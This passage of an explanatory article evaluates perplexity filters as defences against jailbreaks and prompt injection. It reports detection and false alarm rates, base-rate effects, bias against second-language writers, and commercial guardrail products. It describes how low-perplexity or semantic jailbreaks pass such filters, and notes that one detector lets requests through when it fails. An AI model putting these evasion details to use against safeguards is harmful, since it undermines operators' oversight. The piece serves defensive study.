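| Older method | 100% | 100% | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| New method | 67.9% | 94.2% | 16.4% | 9.6% |

The perplexity filter did much better than either guard model on both kinds of attack. This is partly because the prompts contain no harmful requests, so a guard trained on harmful content has little to detect. The filter also benefited because the new prompts were still much less predictable than real ones, with a median character-level perplexity of 3.6 compared with 1.9, or twice the surprisal per character.

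About a third of the new prompts passed the filter at the stricter limit on false alarms. Allowing five times as many false alarms reduced this to about 6%, so the share that gets through depends heavily on how often the operator is willing to flag harmless prompts.

A sample of 735 prompts is also small for setting a 1% threshold, because only eight of them were wrongly flagged. A threshold set on a different sample of the same size could easily have wrongly flagged half or double the intended share of prompts. The prompts came from a single collection written by volunteers, and those sent to a coding tool or a bank's help desk would look different.

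### False alarms on innocent text

Jain and colleagues also ran their filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing how helpful models are. The table gives the share that each filter wrongly flagged:

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
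| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The windowed filter flagged about one harmless prompt in eleven on average. Jain and colleagues considered this unacceptable for a filter that blocks messages, but thought perplexity could still help decide which prompts need another check or which accounts moderators should look at.

The rates vary more than sixfold across scoring models, although the prompts were the same. The thresholds probably account for much of this variation. Each came from the request with the highest perplexity in the harmful collection, so one unusual request could make a filter much looser. Setting a threshold this way also gives no direct control over how many innocent prompts the filter flags.

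Even a perplexity threshold set using harmless text suits only the kind of text it was set on. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) scored several kinds of human-written Czech with one model. Average surprisal corresponds to a perplexity of about 10 for thesis abstracts, 17 for online news, and 27 for a general collection of journalism, fiction and non-fiction. A threshold suited to the abstracts would reject much ordinary journalism.

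Perplexity filters can also wrongly flag prompts that contain code, mathematics or foreign languages. Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity limit, which was set using mostly English text, rejected most Finnish requests.

#### People writing in a second language

A well-known worry is that perplexity discriminates against people writing in a second language. This worry comes from research on a different kind of filter, the detectors schools use to find AI-written essays, many of which treat *low* perplexity as a sign of machine writing. Al Ali and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by Chinese students but only 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders.

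*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) also analysed 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language had significantly lower perplexity, even after the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings. Where authors live only roughly indicates their first language, but the result fits the idea that second-language writers use a narrower range of words and constructions.

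In *Learning to Write Rationally*, Tang and van Hell (2024) found a similar pattern in 11,000 English exam essays by people with eleven first languages. Average surprisal under GPT-2 rose with proficiency and was highest in essays by native speakers.

Unlike an essay detector, a filter for adversarial prompts flags high perplexity. If the English findings carry over to prompts, such a filter should wrongly flag learners of English less often than native speakers. The unfairness that people expect from an essay detector would mostly disappear, although learners who make many spelling mistakes could still be flagged.

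Czech gives a different answer. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 by native schoolchildren, and the learners' essays were clearly harder to predict:

| Essays | Perplexity, native writers | Perplexity, non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 12 |
| Czech | 24 | 32 |

Their explanation is that a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical errors make it less so. Czech words change their endings much more than English words do, so learners have more chances to make an error, and a wrong ending produces improbable tokens. Among advanced learners the difference was small and not statistically significant, but that comparison had only 29 essays in each group.

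False alarms could be more uneven across groups than the averages show. Suppose average surprisal in each group follows a bell curve, which the researchers found to be roughly true. A filter with a threshold that flags 1% of the native Czech essays would then flag about 7% of the learners' essays. Under the same assumption, a threshold that flags 1% of the native English essays would flag almost none of the non-native ones.

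These figures come from essays of several hundred words, scored after the first 50 tokens to give the model enough context. Chat messages are much shorter and their perplexity is less stable, so the rates in a real filter would differ. Also, children of about 13 wrote the American essays, and their mistakes may have raised the perplexity of the native English group.

### How rare attacks change the result

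False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent prompts. The filter catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent prompts, which is about 10,000. The chance that a flagged prompt is really an attack is:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

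A reviewer would therefore read about 112 flagged prompts for each attack found. At one minute per prompt, reading every flagged prompt would take about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. The filter classifies 99% of prompts correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% of them correctly.

The outcome depends far more on the false positive rate than on the share of attacks caught. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would hardly change the reviewer's workload. The next table keeps detection at 90% and varies the false positive rate, starting from roughly the average for Jain and colleagues' windowed filter:

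| False positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 90,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

For even half of the flagged prompts to be real attacks, the filter could flag at most about one innocent prompt in 11,000. Getting the false positive rate that low normally requires a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. In the October 2026 test, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% already reduced detection from 94% to 68%.

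The 90% figure also depends on the attacks being of a kind the filter can detect. If half of the 100 attacks were semantic jailbreaks and the filter missed all of them, it would catch 45 attacks and still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

False alarms are also unevenly distributed among users. If a filter often flags code and Finnish, a few programmers and Finnish speakers will run into it repeatedly while most users never notice it. A service with an overall false alarm rate of 1% could therefore be close to unusable for some of its customers.

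False alarms are less of a problem when a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. Suppose a slower detector examines the 10,089 flagged prompts and, like the first, catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of innocent prompts. If the two detectors' errors are independent, 81 attacks and about 100 innocent prompts remain flagged, which a small team could review. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since unusual text may cause errors in both, but the slower detector would still run on only about 1% of the traffic.

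### What guardrail products use now

Perplexity checks have not disappeared from commercial software. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for the company's NeMo Guardrails library, describes two of them. Both use GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, to compute perplexity. The documentation gives these results for the default settings:

| What the check flags | Attacks caught | Innocent prompts flagged |
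|---|---|---|
| High perplexity at the beginning or end of a prompt | 49 of 50 prompts with gibberish strings | 0.04% |
| A high value of length divided by perplexity | 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks | 7.4% |

The check on beginnings and endings is a modern version of the original idea. It measures perplexity where optimised strings usually appear, so a long request cannot dilute their effect on the score, and it skips texts of 20 words or fewer, whose perplexity is unreliable. Its false positive rate is very low. If all 100 attacks in the million-prompt example contained gibberish of this kind, the check would catch about 98 and raise about 400 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be a real attack.

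The detection rate is probably inflated. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attack prompts, which guaranteed that nearly all of them would exceed it. New attacks could easily fall below that threshold, and there is no reason to expect the check to work on semantic jailbreaks.

The check that divides length by perplexity flags text for being long and predictable, which is more surprising. A prompt of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 20 scores 100, which is above the default limit of about 90. A prompt of the same length with a perplexity of 40 scores 50 and passes. The rule presumably works because many human-written jailbreaks are long stories or lists of instructions in plain English.

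Lowering the perplexity of a long prompt can make this check flag it, so low perplexity does not always help a prompt get past filters. The check is weak, however. It would catch about 31 of the 100 attacks and raise about 74,000 false alarms, or roughly 2,400 for each attack caught. When NVIDIA inspected the false positives, it found that many resembled the instructions operators give to models and that others were mislabeled in the data.

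NVIDIA warns that both checks will produce significantly more false positives on code and on text in other languages. This agrees with the other evidence about unusual text for the check on beginnings and endings, but it seems odd for the check on length and perplexity, since high perplexity should *lower* that score. One possible explanation is the effect that led the October 2026 researchers to score characters. GPT-2 splits many non-Latin characters into several tokens, some of them very predictable, which could make foreign text seem more predictable than it is. Code may also contain long repetitive stretches.

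The checks also add delay. In NVIDIA's tests on prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, they took an average of 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor in the recommended kind of setup, and about two seconds without one. A service can avoid most of this delay by getting the probabilities from the model that answers the prompt, but it then needs a new threshold every time it changes models. An earlier NVIDIA guide, *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, gives the same thresholds and scoring model, so the defaults have stayed the same through at least one revision of the documentation.

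OxideShield, a smaller vendor, takes a similar approach. According to its documentation, *PerplexityGuard* uses character-level perplexity to look for gibberish suffixes, and it can also block very uniform (low-entropy) text as a possible sign of an attack.

Other products use classifiers or language models that respond to the content of a prompt. NVIDIA itself offers a trained alternative, *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, which it describes as ready for commercial use. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* uses a language model to check whether an AI agent's actions still match what the user wanted. It inspects the agent's function calls and the data they return, so it can catch a fluent injection that makes the agent do something else. The *Guardrails* catalogue on Mozilla.ai's documentation site lists several trained classifiers and hosted detectors for prompt injection.

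Even filters meant to catch gibberish may not calculate perplexity. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a plain perplexity filter alongside LLM Guard, a popular toolkit whose gibberish scanner is a trained model. An attacker cannot predict from a prompt's low perplexity how such a scanner will respond to it.

Trained detectors also have weaknesses. Microsoft says it trained and tested *Prompt Shields*, its service for detecting jailbreaks and injections, in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. In the October 2026 test, the two guard models missed most of the prompts that a perplexity filter caught. Replacing a perplexity filter with a classifier changes which innocent users are wrongly flagged and which attacks are missed, so an operator who can run both has some reason to keep a perplexity check for gibberish.

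### What a pass shows

Passing a perplexity filter shows only that one model's score for the prompt fell within one threshold. A filter that accepts 99.9% of all text is much easier to pass than one that accepts 90%, so a paper that reports a pass should also report the filter's false positive rate on relevant benign prompts. Without that figure, a high pass rate could simply mean that the researchers chose a loose threshold.

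In a deployed product, a prompt can also get through without passing the check. NVIDIA's jailbreak detection lets a request through if the detector is unavailable or takes too long, and returns no error to the program that sent it. A tester who checks only whether prompts get through could mistake a detector failure for a successful attack.

Passing several different filters is better evidence that a prompt will get past automatic defences than passing one. For example, the prompts that passed the October 2026 filter might still fail a windowed check or a guard model. But adding more perplexity filters gives limited reassurance, because they all work from token probabilities and tend to miss the same attacks.

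None of these tests asked people to look at the prompts, which the October 2026 paper lists among its limitations. Its English prompts contained sentences that broke off midway and invented product names. A reader might well find these odd, even though about a third of the prompts passed the stricter setting. Many of the semantic jailbreaks in the August audit openly ask a model to play a character who ignores the rules. A moderator could recognise the purpose of such a prompt at once, even though the detector did not flag its wording as unusual.

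People also accept much of what filters reject. A programmer would not find a line of code alarming, a Czech teacher would not be alarmed by a wrong word ending, and an investor would expect a financial answer to be full of figures. Readers can use a text's subject, setting and apparent purpose to explain its odd features. They can also notice when a fluent sentence does not belong. The experts did so with the claims of popularity that Alazraki and colleagues' filter mostly passed.
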